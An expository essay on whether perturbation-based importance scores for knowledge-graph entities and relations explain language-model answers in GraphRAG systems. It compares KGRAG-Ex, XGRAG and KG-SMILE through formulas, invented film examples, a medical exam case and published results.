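# Do importance scores for knowledge-graph entities and relations explain a language model's answers?

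## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and the question at issue

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Its nodes stand for entities, such as people, cities, diseases and films, and its edges, the labelled arrows between nodes, stand for relations. Researchers still disagree over the definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) uses an inclusive one, a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world", with entities as nodes and relations as edges. The term "knowledge graph" goes back to at least 1972, but its current use dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, and DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, are open to anyone. Many companies, including Amazon, Bloomberg and Uber, keep their own graphs.

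The basic unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, which states one fact as entity, relation, entity. A later survey with the same main title, *Knowledge Graphs* (2023), gives the example (Bill Gates, founderOf, Microsoft). The relation has a direction, so swapping the two entities produces a different claim, which in this example is false. Triples suit single facts better than general ones. Hogan and colleagues point out that an edge can represent "Santiago is the capital of Chile", whereas "all capitals are cities" needs a rule on top of the graph. They also note that a graph handles missing information by omitting the edge. Deleting a triple therefore produces a graph that lacks the fact but doesn't contradict it.

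### One question, from graph to answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On their own they often get facts wrong, particularly recent, private or specialised ones. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for relevant material and adds it to the question before the model answers. GraphRAG is the variant that fetches the material from a knowledge graph.

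The name GraphRAG also has a narrower sense. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses it for one design, which Microsoft has released as open source, where a language model builds an entity graph from documents and then summarizes groups of related entities. Surveys of the field use the name for the whole family of systems. The broader sense is more useful here because the methods for scoring facts do not depend on Microsoft's design. *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into indexing, retrieval and generation. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five components: a query processor, a retriever, an organizer, a generator and a data source.

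In an invented example, the question is "In which country was the director of film F born?" and the graph contains four relevant triples.

| Label | Triple | The same fact as a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | (F, directed by, D) | The director of F is D. |
| t2 | (D, born in, C) | D's birthplace is the city C. |
| t3 | (C, located in, K) | C lies in the country K. |
| t4 | (D, country of birth, K) | D's country of birth is K. |

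**Building the graph.** The operator can use an existing graph such as Wikidata or have a language model extract triples from documents. *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) uses extraction to build a medical graph. It splits a corpus into chunks, prompts a model to extract triples from each chunk, and labels every triple with the name of its source file. The resulting graph has 53,411 nodes and 133,287 edges. Extraction can create duplicate nodes, such as "Dr. Watson" and "Watson", which *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) merges before it scores anything. If the director D had two nodes under two spellings, t1 might point to one while t2 and t4 started from the other, and no path would lead from the film to the country.

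**Retrieving a subgraph.** Peng and colleagues describe a common method that starts from the entities in the question, adds every entity within two steps, and keeps all the relations among them. The film question mentions only F. One step leads to D, and a second leads from D to C (along t2) and to K (along t4). All four triples run between these four entities, so the retriever returns all four triples. In a real graph it would also return D's other films and the cast of F, and a later stage would remove whatever looked least similar to the question. Balanos and colleagues instead look for the shortest path between the entities in the question, which suits a question about two medical conditions. With a single film there would be no path to find, and the system would presumably fall back on ordinary text search.

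**Writing the subgraph as text.** Most language models accept only a sequence of tokens, so the system has to turn the subgraph into one. Peng and colleagues list several formats, including plain tables of edges, template sentences, and code-like notations. The right-hand column of the table above uses a template. Balanos and colleagues turn each path into what they call a pseudo-paragraph. The model receives only the resulting text, so deleting a node or an edge removes some words from its input.

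**Generating the answer.** The model receives the question together with the sentences and produces, if all goes well, "K".

Peng and colleagues put the whole procedure into one formula. Write $q$ for the question, $G$ for the full graph, $S$ for the retrieved subgraph and $a$ for an answer. Then, in slightly different notation from theirs,

$$P(a \mid q, G) \approx P_{\text{retrieve}}(S \mid q, G) \times P_{\text{generate}}(a \mid q, S).$$

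Here $P_{\text{retrieve}}$ is the probability that the retriever picks this subgraph, and $P_{\text{generate}}$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ from the question and the subgraph. An exact version would sum over every subgraph the retriever might pick, but the number of subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so the approximation keeps only the best one. In this formula, a fact can affect the answer by changing what the retriever returns or by changing what the model does with it.

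### Memorised knowledge and temperature

A language model can draw on the many facts stored in its weights during training as well as on the retrieved text. It may well answer "K" without the graph if F is a famous film, but it probably cannot if F is an obscure short from last month. Balanos and colleagues give reliance on this stored knowledge as a cause of factual errors and of reasoning that nobody can trace, and these problems are much of the reason for using retrieval. But the stored knowledge remains available whatever the retriever returns, even if the prompt instructs the model to use only the supplied facts.

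There is also an element of chance. At each step the model assigns a score $z_i$ to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature, $T$, governs how the system turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, so by convention "temperature 0" means always choosing that token. At temperature 1, the system samples tokens according to the model's own probabilities. If the answer is a single token, and the model gives K a probability of 0.9 and some other country 0.1, then on average one run in ten at temperature 1 will name the other country even when the graph is unchanged. A single run on the full graph and a single run on the graph without t3 will therefore give different answers 18 per cent of the time, even if removing t3 has no effect.

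Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, tested temperatures 0 and 1 on ten questions about a small diabetes graph. They measured how well their importance scores picked out the nodes they had marked as relevant, using a statistic that equals 1 when every relevant node outranks every irrelevant one and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance. The average was 0.878 at temperature 0 and 0.744 at temperature 1. Ten questions are few, but a lower score at temperature 1 is what one would expect if random sampling adds noise to the comparison.

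Their explanation of the difference is harder to accept. They write that the system strictly fetches triples from the graph at temperature 0 and lets in part of the model's internal knowledge at temperature 1. But temperature acts on the next-token scores after the model has computed them, and by then both the retrieved text and the memorised facts have affected those scores. A model at temperature 0 can answer the film question entirely from memory and give the same answer every time.

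### Support, influence and use

With the example in place, it is possible to ask three different things about a triple such as t4.

Whether a fact supports the answer is a question about the fact and the answer only, so a person could settle it without running the model. Given t1, which identifies the director, t4 is an excellent reason to answer "K". Without t1, t4 is only a fact about somebody called D. The triples t2 and t3 also support "K", but slightly less strongly, because they rely on a general premise that no triple in the graph contains, that a person born in a city was born in the country where that city lies. This is usually true, but somebody born in Lviv in 1930 was born in Poland, and the city is now in Ukraine.

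The triple t4 influenced the answer if the model would have given a different output on that occasion had t4 been different or absent. This is a causal question, and reading the triples cannot settle it, because the model might have answered "K" from t2 and t3, or from memory. In that case t4 supports the answer, but removing it changes nothing. An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can also change the model's answer without supporting it.

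How did the model use it? This question is about the process between the input and the output. The model might have copied "K" from t4. It might have combined t2 with t3 and ignored t4. It might have taken only the name D from the graph and recalled a memorised fact about where D comes from. Or it might have ignored the relations and produced "K" because K was the only country in the prompt. The output is "K" in every case. Deleting t1 would probably disrupt the first three processes, at least for a film whose director the model has not memorised, so a large effect from deleting t1 would not show which of the three had occurred.

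### What the authors claim for their scores

An importance score is a number for an element of the graph, computed from how much the answer changes when someone removes or alters that element. On its face, the score measures influence, but the people who compute such scores tend to claim that they show more than that.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues write that their method, KG-SMILE, enables a GraphRAG system "to explain why that answer was generated", and they repeat the claim almost word for word in their conclusion. They also speak of "reasoning traces". The user gets a drawing of the graph in which a stronger colour marks a more important node or edge. The drawing lacks the sequence of steps that one would ordinarily expect of a trace.

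Li and colleagues begin by saying that existing tools leave unanswered how the model "synthesizes information from various graph components to arrive at its final answer". XGRAG ranks nodes or edges by giving each a score, scaled so that the most influential one gets 1. Such scores are an odd way to explain synthesis, because if the model combined t2 with t3, two separate numbers do not describe how it did so. Later, when discussing what users want from the ranking, they call its top items "pieces of evidence". That phrase seems to describe only what a ranking contains, and it is easier to defend than a claim about synthesis.

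In a worked case from Balanos and colleagues, an exam question describes a baby whose kidneys never formed, which left too little amniotic fluid and so caused underdeveloped lungs. It asks whether doctors would class this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The textbook answer is a sequence, since each defect causes the next. The system retrieved a path that ran through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn, and chose "an association". When the researchers removed the hypertension node, it switched to "a sequence". The user reads that this condition was the most important one for answering the question and "had the biggest impact on the result". That may be right as a report of influence, but the user isn't told that the influence was towards the wrong option, or why a sentence about high blood pressure in the lungs should have had that effect.

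The opposing view is that a ranking only identifies evidence. Its proponents can accept every score as accurate and still deny that the scores explain the answer, because the scores don't show how the model used the facts. Defenders of the scores can fairly reply that people often answer a "why" question by naming the thing that made the difference, without describing any mechanism. Some philosophical accounts of explanation support this reply.

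Part of the disagreement arises because developers and auditors need different things from the scores. Li and colleagues recommend XGRAG to developers who want to find the element behind a wrong answer. A reliable measure of influence may be enough for that job. The developer of the medical system, for example, would check the hypertension node. Li and colleagues also recommend XGRAG for auditing a model's reasoning in medicine and finance, to make sure that its conclusions rest on valid evidence. An auditor of the film system would want to know whether the model worked out the country from the triples, or remembered it and would have given the same answer even if the triples had been wrong. It is much less clear that she could learn this from a ranking.

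## How importance scores are computed

KGRAG-Ex, XGRAG and KG-SMILE all perturb the graph, meaning that they deliberately change it, then run the language model again and compare the new answer with the original. They differ in what they remove, how they compare answers and how they calculate each element's score from the comparisons. Two methods can therefore give the same triple very different scores even when their findings about the model's behavior are compatible.

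### Where the methods come from

Importance scores predate retrieval-augmented generation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains individual outputs of any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. To explain why a classifier labelled a text "atheism", LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula gives every word a coefficient, and the words with the largest coefficients make up the explanation. Copies that keep most of the words count for more in the fit, because the formula only has to match the classifier on texts similar to the original.

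In one of their examples, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on texts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those examples were in the atheism class.

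Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that deletion can miss the reason for a model's output. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, hiding patches of the picture won't show why, because the tint is everywhere. Similarly, removing triples doesn't test whether the order of the facts in a prompt affects the answer.

Two systems from 2024 apply perturbation to retrieved text. RAG-Ex, by Viju Sudhi and colleagues, removes words or sentences from the text and treats a piece as important if the answer changes a lot without it. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) describes RAGE, which works with whole retrieved sources and looks for counterfactuals, meaning changes to the input that would have changed the answer. It tries every combination of one source before combinations of two, so it finds small combinations first. It also reorders the sources to find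 the order closest to the original that changes the answer. Four sources have 16 combinations and 24 orders, and both numbers grow quickly as sources are added, so RAGE can work from a random sample. Before comparing answers, it converts them to lower case and removes punctuation and stray spaces, so "K." and "k" count as the same answer.

RAGE's counterfactuals are sets and orderings of sources, not scores for each source. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) also uses no scores, and looks for if-then rules about which sources are present. In the film example from the previous section, such a rule might be "if t1 and t4 are both present, the answer is K".

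Most of the graph methods went back to scoring single elements. Balanos and colleagues say KGRAG-Ex builds on both RAG-Ex and RAGE. Li and colleagues take XGRAG's basic scheme from RAG-Ex and call it "Perturb-Generate-Compare". KG-SMILE is based on SMILE, a 2023 variant of LIME that compares outputs using statistical distances.

### KGRAG-Ex counts changed answers

KGRAG-Ex begins by having a language model extract the entities from the question, and matches them to nodes in its medical graph. Once it has written out the shortest path between them, it removes one part of the path at a time, in one of three ways:

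- Node removal takes out an entity and leaves the relations on either side of it with a missing end.
- Edge removal takes out a relation and leaves both of its entities in place.
- Sub-path removal takes out several neighbouring parts together, typically a whole triple.

A path with $n$ entities has $n-1$ relations and $n-1$ triples. Removing each entity, relation and triple in turn therefore takes $n + 2(n-1) = 3n - 2$ runs of the model, plus one run with nothing removed. A path with three entities takes seven runs with a removal and one without.

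The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so comparing two answers only means checking whether the letter has changed. Balanos and colleagues give their scoring rule in words: the most influential element is the one that causes the most changes across the different removals. Write $a_0$ for the original answer and $a_p$ for the answer after removal $p$. Then the rule amounts to

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{p \text{ involving } e} \mathbf{1}[a_p \neq a_0],$$

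where the bracket equals 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. The score is a whole number, and a change from a right answer to a wrong one counts exactly as much as a change from wrong to right.

The system also uses the path's text to guide a search through a collection of medical articles. Removing a node can therefore change the answer because the deleted words are missing from the model's input or because the search returns different articles, and a count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these causes.

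Balanos and colleagues compared the types of removal on questions from two benchmarks, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and MMLU (57 subjects).

| Benchmark | Examples | Node removal | Edge removal | Sub-path removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 128 | 41 | 30 | 57 |
| MMLU | 37 | 6 | 8 | 23 |

The counts in each row add up to the number of examples, so each example seems to be counted under the type of removal that affected it most. Sub-path removal accounts for 45 per cent of the MedMCQA examples and 62 per cent of the MMLU ones. Balanos and colleagues expected this, since it deletes the most. They rank nodes ahead of edges, which is true for MedMCQA but not for MMLU, though the MMLU numbers are tiny. We can't work out from the table how often a given type of removal changes an answer, because they don't report how many removals they tried.

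Removing elements near the start of a path changed the answer more often than removing elements further along. Among the nodes in a path, those with the most connections in the graph and those with the fewest seemed to matter most. This last result is easy to overinterpret, because in a path of three nodes, two must have either the most or the fewest connections, whatever they contain.

### A medical question from start to finish

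The exam question from the previous section, about the baby whose kidneys never formed, shows how the counting works. Its options are (A) association, (B) dysplasia, (C) sequence, and (D) syndrome.

The retrieved path runs from pulmonary hypoplasia (the underdeveloped lungs) through persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn to oligohydramnios (the shortage of amniotic fluid). Balanos and colleagues give one example of each type of removal. The table shortens the names of the two lung conditions to "hypoplasia" and "hypertension".

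| Removed | What remained of the path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | hypoplasia → *is risk factor for* → hypertension; hypertension → *has risk factor* → oligohydramnios | A |
| The node "hypertension" | hypoplasia → *is risk factor for* → (blank); (blank) → *has risk factor* → oligohydramnios | C |
| The edge "has risk factor" | hypoplasia → *is risk factor for* → hypertension; hypertension, oligohydramnios (no relation between them) | C |
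| The triple linking hypertension to oligohydramnios | hypoplasia → *is risk factor for* → hypertension | A |

The message to the user mentions only hypertension. A more technical message for developers shows that removing the hypertension node changed the answer twice and removing the oligohydramnios node changed it once.

These totals make sense if the system credits a removed edge to the entities at both ends. Removing the node then gives hypertension one point, and removing the edge gives hypertension and oligohydramnios one point each, so hypertension has two points and oligohydramnios has one. If the system counted this way, the technical message is slightly imprecise, because the run that gave oligohydramnios its point left that word in the text and removed only the relation next to it.

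Balanos and colleagues do not print the official answer, but medical references support C. *Renal Agenesis/Hypoplasia*, from the US public health agency CDC, uses the name "Potter sequence" for the pattern of defects that accompanies the loss of both kidneys, including underdeveloped lungs. Option D also has some support, since CDC's *4.8 Congenital Malformations of Genital Organs Hypospadias (Q54.0–Q54.9)* gives the name as "Potter sequence (syndrome)". But *MFM Physician Discussion Series*, a set of slides for doctors, gives "sequence" as the preferred term because the findings arise from one initiating event and not from a shared genetic cause. If C is correct, the model was wrong with the full path and right after two of the three removals.

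### XGRAG measures how far the answer moves

XGRAG works with answers written in ordinary sentences, where checking for an exact match would be too crude. It relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity,

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

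which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

XGRAG first uses this measure to merge duplicate entities. It links two nodes if they have the same type, such as person or object, and the similarity of their names reaches a threshold. It then merges each set of linked nodes into one. In one story, "Gold Watch", "Watch" and "The Watch" become a single entity. The system keeps the node with the most connections, transfers the other nodes' edges and descriptions to it, and drops any edge that would now run from the node to itself. Links can form a chain, so two names that do not much resemble each other may end up in the same group because each resembles a third.

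The merging happens before the model writes its original answer, so the scores apply to the answer the model gives from the merged subgraph. The same system might have given a different answer without merging.

Next, XGRAG changes one element at a time. Node removal deletes an entity and every triple that contains it. In the film example, deleting the director D removes t1, t2 and t4 and leaves only t3 (the city C lies in the country K). KGRAG-Ex would have kept the relations from the removed triples, without the deleted entity. Edge removal deletes one triple but keeps its entities. XGRAG can also replace an entity's name with a synonym, which keeps every fact and tests only whether the model is sensitive to the wording.

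For each changed subgraph, the model writes a new answer. If $a_0$ is the original answer and $a_p$ the answer after a change to element $p$, the importance of $p$ is

$$\text{Imp}(p) = 1 - \text{sim}(a_0, a_p).$$

XGRAG then divides each score by the highest score for that question:

$$\text{Imp}_{\text{norm}}(p) = \frac{\text{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'} \text{Imp}(p')}.$$

This example applies the formulas to the film graph without t4, so the model has to connect the director to the country through the city. Its original answer is "The director of F was born in K." The new answers and their similarities to the original are invented.

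| Triple removed | New answer | Similarity | Importance | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (F, directed by, D) | "The director was born in K." | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| t2 (D, born in, C) | "The director's birthplace is not given." | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |
| t3 (C, located in, K) | "The director of F was born in C." | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Triple t2 scores four times as high as t3, even though removing either one leaves the user without an answer, since neither new reply names a country. The scores differ because "born in C" is worded much like "born in K", and an embedding may well place the two sentences near each other. Checking only whether the country has changed, as KGRAG-Ex does with the chosen letter, would give t2 and t3 one point each and t1 none.

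Dividing by the highest score makes normalised values meaningful only within a single question. The highest-scoring element gets a 1 even if removing it had little effect, and if no removal changes the answer, the formula divides zero by zero.

*Towards Explainable Multi-Agent Systems with GraphRAG*, by Slany, Amling and colleagues, applies the same subtraction to larger pieces of a graph. Several programs, called agents, each contribute a subgraph, and the score measures the effect of removing one agent's contribution. The paper's example is a request to summarise a researcher's publications on financial audits. Removing the publication gave a score of 0.3984, and the model produced vague praise for the researcher's contributions to the field. Removing the subject area gave 0.2288. Removing the researcher gave only 0.0482, although the summary no longer mentioned her name. XGRAG's normalisation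 would turn these scores into 1, 0.57 and 0.12.

### KG-SMILE removes groups and fits a regression

KG-SMILE removes random groups of triples. In the notation of Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues, a perturbed graph is

$$P(G) = G - \{T_{i1}, T_{i2}, \dots, T_{in}\},$$

where the $T$s are the triples missing from run $i$. They tried 10, 20, 30, 60 and 120 perturbations and settled on 20 as the best balance between accuracy and efficiency. As the formula has it, the triples disappear from the knowledge graph itself, so a removal can affect what the system retrieves as well as what the model does with it. XGRAG alters the subgraph after retrieval.

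**Comparing the answers.** KG-SMILE turns each answer into an embedding and measures the Wasserstein distance between the new answer and the original. This distance comes from a problem about moving earth: given two piles of different shapes, how much work does it take to turn one into the other? For two lists of $n$ numbers $x_j$ and $y_j$, the formula in the paper reduces to

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j - y_j|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

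For $p = 1$, the lists (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.7) have gaps of 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the distance between them is 0.1. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues then convert the distance into a similarity, which they call the inverse Wasserstein distance. They report that the plain distance tended to pick out nodes with "the opposite influence". This is probably because removing an important triple increases the distance between the answers and decreases their similarity, so coefficients fitted to the distance have the opposite sign from those fitted to the similarity.

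**Fitting the scores.** After 20 runs, the system has 20 similarities, each belonging to a different group of missing triples. It needs to work out how much each triple contributed. A linear regression does this by looking for the numbers $\beta$ that best fit

$$S_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_{i1} + \beta_2 P_{i2} + \dots + \beta_k P_{ik} + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $S_i$ is the similarity in run $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is whatever the formula fails to fit. On the natural reading, $P_{i1}$ equals 1 if run $i$ removed the first triple and 0 if it did not. The coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_k$ are the importance scores. (The published equation also contains weights, which come in below.)

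The film example shows how this can work even if no run removes a triple on its own. Suppose the similarity is 1 with nothing removed, 0.55 without t1 and t2, 0.50 without t2 and t3, and 0.85 without t1 and t3. The losses are then 0.45, 0.50 and 0.15. They add up to 1.10, which counts each triple twice, so the total for the three triples is 0.55. Subtracting each pair's loss from that total leaves 0.10 for t3, 0.05 for t1 and 0.40 for t2. These values match the XGRAG table, except that they have a minus sign when written as coefficients. The match is exact only because each pair's loss in this invented example is the sum of the losses for its two triples, which may not be true of a real model.

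**Weighting the runs.** LIME gives more weight to perturbed inputs that stay close to the original. Its weight for a perturbed input $z$ is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x$ is the original input, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. An identical copy has distance 0 and gets the maximum weight of 1. The formula printed for KG-SMILE has the same shape,

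$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

but $C_i$ is the cosine similarity between the original graph and the perturbed one. Putting a similarity where LIME has a distance turns the weighting upside down, as one can check by setting $\sigma = 1$ and using 1 minus the similarity as the distance.

| Perturbed graph | Similarity | Distance | Weight from LIME's formula | Weight from KG-SMILE's formula |
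|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly intact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Heavily cut | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The printed formula gives the heavily cut graph about twice the weight of the nearly intact one. If these weights were used in a regression like LIME's, the scores would depend mostly on runs in which much of the graph was missing, although the user wants to know what mattered when the whole graph was present. This may only be a misprint, since replacing $C_i$ with $1 - C_i$ would fix the formula, and the software may already do that.

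The weights also enter the regression in an unusual place. LIME chooses its coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $g$ is the prediction of the linear formula. A large weight makes an error on that input expensive. In KG-SMILE's published equation, each weight $W$ multiplies a predictor instead, giving terms such as $\beta_1 W_{i1} P_{i1}$, and all the squared errors count equally. The weight then changes the size of the coefficient. Suppose removing t2 always lowers the similarity by 0.40. If its weight is 0.85, the coefficient has to be about −0.47 for the product to come out right, and if the weight is 0.41, it has to be about −0.98. The same triple with the same effect would get a score twice as large. Here too the program may differ from the page, because Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues describe their method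 as weighted linear regression, which normally puts the weights on the errors.

The equations remove whole triples, but the picture that the user sees colours nodes and edges separately. No equation shows how to divide a triple's coefficient between its two entities and the relation that joins them.

The way the system produces its answer also affects the importance scores. In one variation, Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues had the system reword the question several times, discard replies such as "I do not know" and combine the rest into a single answer. They report that KG-SMILE still highlighted the correct part of the graph but spread the emphasis over more nodes.

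### How many model runs the scores need

LIME explains an output by running the model on many perturbed samples, which is practical when the model is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain an output from a simple classifier in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. A language model is much slower and is often billed by the token, so the number of runs matters much more.

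The number of runs RAG-Ex needs depends on the length of the retrieved text. Balanos and colleagues ran it with a five-token window, deleting five tokens at a time. Deleting one or two tokens often had little effect on the answer, and deleting whole paragraphs sometimes had inconsistent effects. They compared RAG-Ex's average cost per question with that of KGRAG-Ex.

| | MMLU: model calls | MMLU: tokens | MedMCQA: model calls | MedMCQA: tokens |
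|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | 65 | 4,032 | 61 | 3,661 |
| KGRAG-Ex | 20 | 2,112 | 19 | 2,180.5 |

KGRAG-Ex needs about 69 per cent fewer calls than RAG-Ex on both benchmarks. Token use falls less, by 48 per cent on MMLU and 40 per cent on MedMCQA, because each KGRAG-Ex call uses more tokens. These reductions come partly from KGRAG-Ex perturbing only the path from the graph, whereas RAG-Ex works through all the retrieved text.

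XGRAG needs one run for each element, plus one for the original answer. The film graph with all four triples has four entities, so node removal would take five runs. Li and colleagues chose LightRAG, a lightweight retrieval system, to limit the computation each run needs. They cite figures of about 610,000 tokens to retrieve material for one question with Microsoft's GraphRAG, and fewer than 100 with LightRAG. If every run repeated the retrieval, explaining an answer from a 50-entity subgraph would take about 30 million tokens with GraphRAG. The LightRAG figure covers only retrieval, but the model still has to read the subgraph and write an answer in each run.

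KG-SMILE uses 20 perturbations whatever the size of the graph. In the configuration that Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues preferred, an explanation took 25.2 seconds on a standard Google Colab machine, and the alternatives took between 17 and 27 seconds. On a larger graph, KG-SMILE would have to score more triples from the same 20 answers.

All these figures assume one run per perturbation. At a temperature above 0, the answer can change by chance, so a careful user would repeat each run and compare averages. Five repeats would increase KGRAG-Ex's calls from 20 to 100, which is more than RAG-Ex needs for a single pass.

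## Supporting an answer and influencing it

Checking an importance score requires an independent way to tell which elements mattered. Li and colleagues compared their scores with lists of relevant elements, as did Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues. But an element can be relevant because it supports the answer or because it influenced the answer, and a list of supporting elements is a poor check on a score meant to measure influence.

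### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers use "attribution" for two ways of tracing a model's output back to its sources. Those who work on citations look for sources that support a statement, while those who study training data look for the documents that led the model to make it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution, and puts both into one notation.

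Let $z$ be a statement in the model's output, read together with the question, and let $s$ be a possible source. Then

$$v_{\text{corr}}(z, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ corroborates } z, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the strict sense, "corroborates" means that the source contains the statement word for word. In looser senses, it means that the statement paraphrases something in the source or follows logically from it. In every sense, the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

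Contributive attribution does depend on the model. Write $y_{-s}$ for the output the model would have given without source $s$. In one version of the definition, $s$ contributed to $z$ if

$$v_{\text{corr}}(z, y_{-s}) = 0,$$

which means that the new output no longer backs up the original statement. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that states the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers". If the model would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers" without some source, that source contributed, because the vaguer answer does not establish the original figure. If it would have answered "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the length is the same.

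In this definition, "without source $s$" means retraining the model with $s$ missing. Worledge and colleagues restrict contributive attribution to training data, and retraining a large model for every document would take too much compute to be practical. An appendix to their paper discusses text in the prompt as another kind of source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) then applied both terms to the prompt. Its method scores the sentences in a prompt by removing random sets of them and fitting a linear formula to the results, much as KG-SMILE does with triples. Each removal takes one more run of the model and no retraining, which makes contributive attribution practical.

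The importance scores for knowledge graphs are contributive in this sense. XGRAG's formula resembles the one above, but uses a graded comparison of the two answers instead of a yes-or-no check.

Some users need to know both what supports an answer and what influenced it. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract. She wants to know whether the model borrowed clauses from contracts written for other states, which is a question about influence. She also wants to know whether the contract complies with local law, and for that she may need a statute newer than the model.

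### One without the other

A statute or textbook that appeared after the model was trained can support an answer, but it cannot have influenced that answer unless somebody put it in the prompt. Even a source in the prompt can support an answer without influencing it, if the model would have given the same answer from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a contributive method should in that case attribute the answer to no part of the prompt.

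A fact can influence an answer without supporting it when the model misreads the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model makes a false statement because it misinterprets something in the prompt. A search for supporting sources may find nothing, since nothing in the prompt backs up the statement, but a contributive method should find the misread fact.

Adding one triple to the film example shows this. Let t5 be (F, premiered in, N), where N is a country other than K. Suppose the model treats t5 as information about the director's origins and answers "N", but would have answered "K" without t5. Then t5 caused the answer, even though a premiere in N is almost no reason to think the director was born there. The hypertension node in the exam question from Balanos and colleagues looks like a real instance, since it led the model to "an association" without being a good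 reason for that answer.

### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues criticise KGRAG-Ex for lacking any test of explanation quality, and built one for XGRAG. They used thirteen texts, including "Goldilocks and the Three Bears", a Sherlock Holmes story and an article on the 2007 Monaco Grand Prix, and they list five sample questions for each. Five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, generated the answers.

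To decide which elements a good explanation should pick out, they assumed that the most relevant evidence is whatever is most similar in meaning to the answer. For an element $p$ and the model's original answer $a_0$,

$$\text{rel}(p) = \text{sim}(a_0, p),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. An element counts as relevant if this exceeds 0.5. In their example, Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle "set off to wash clothes", so the node "Clothes" qualifies, and so does the triple giving Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle's occupation as washerwoman.

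XGRAG in turn labels an element important if its normalised score exceeds 0.5. The F1 score measures how well the two sets of labels agree. It combines precision $P$, the share of the elements XGRAG picked that are on the relevant list, with recall $R$, the share of the relevant list that XGRAG picked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

If a method picks four elements and three of them are among the six relevant ones, it has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. The table also gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the position the method gives the most relevant element. The last three columns show how much the top of the method's ranking overlaps with the top of the relevance ranking.

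| Method and what it removes | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex, words | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| RAG-Ex, sentences | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| XGRAG, nodes | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| XGRAG, edges | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

XGRAG's headline improvement of 14.81 per cent over RAG-Ex is the relative increase in F1 from 0.54 for words to 0.62 for nodes. Li and colleagues also write that XGRAG does better on every measure, both for nodes against words and for edges against sentences, but this is not true of their edge results. Removing edges gives a higher F1 and mean reciprocal rank than removing sentences, but the same score on the top 30 per cent and lower scores on the top 10 and top 50 per cent. The edge results matter because each edge here is a whole triple, which states an individual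 fact.

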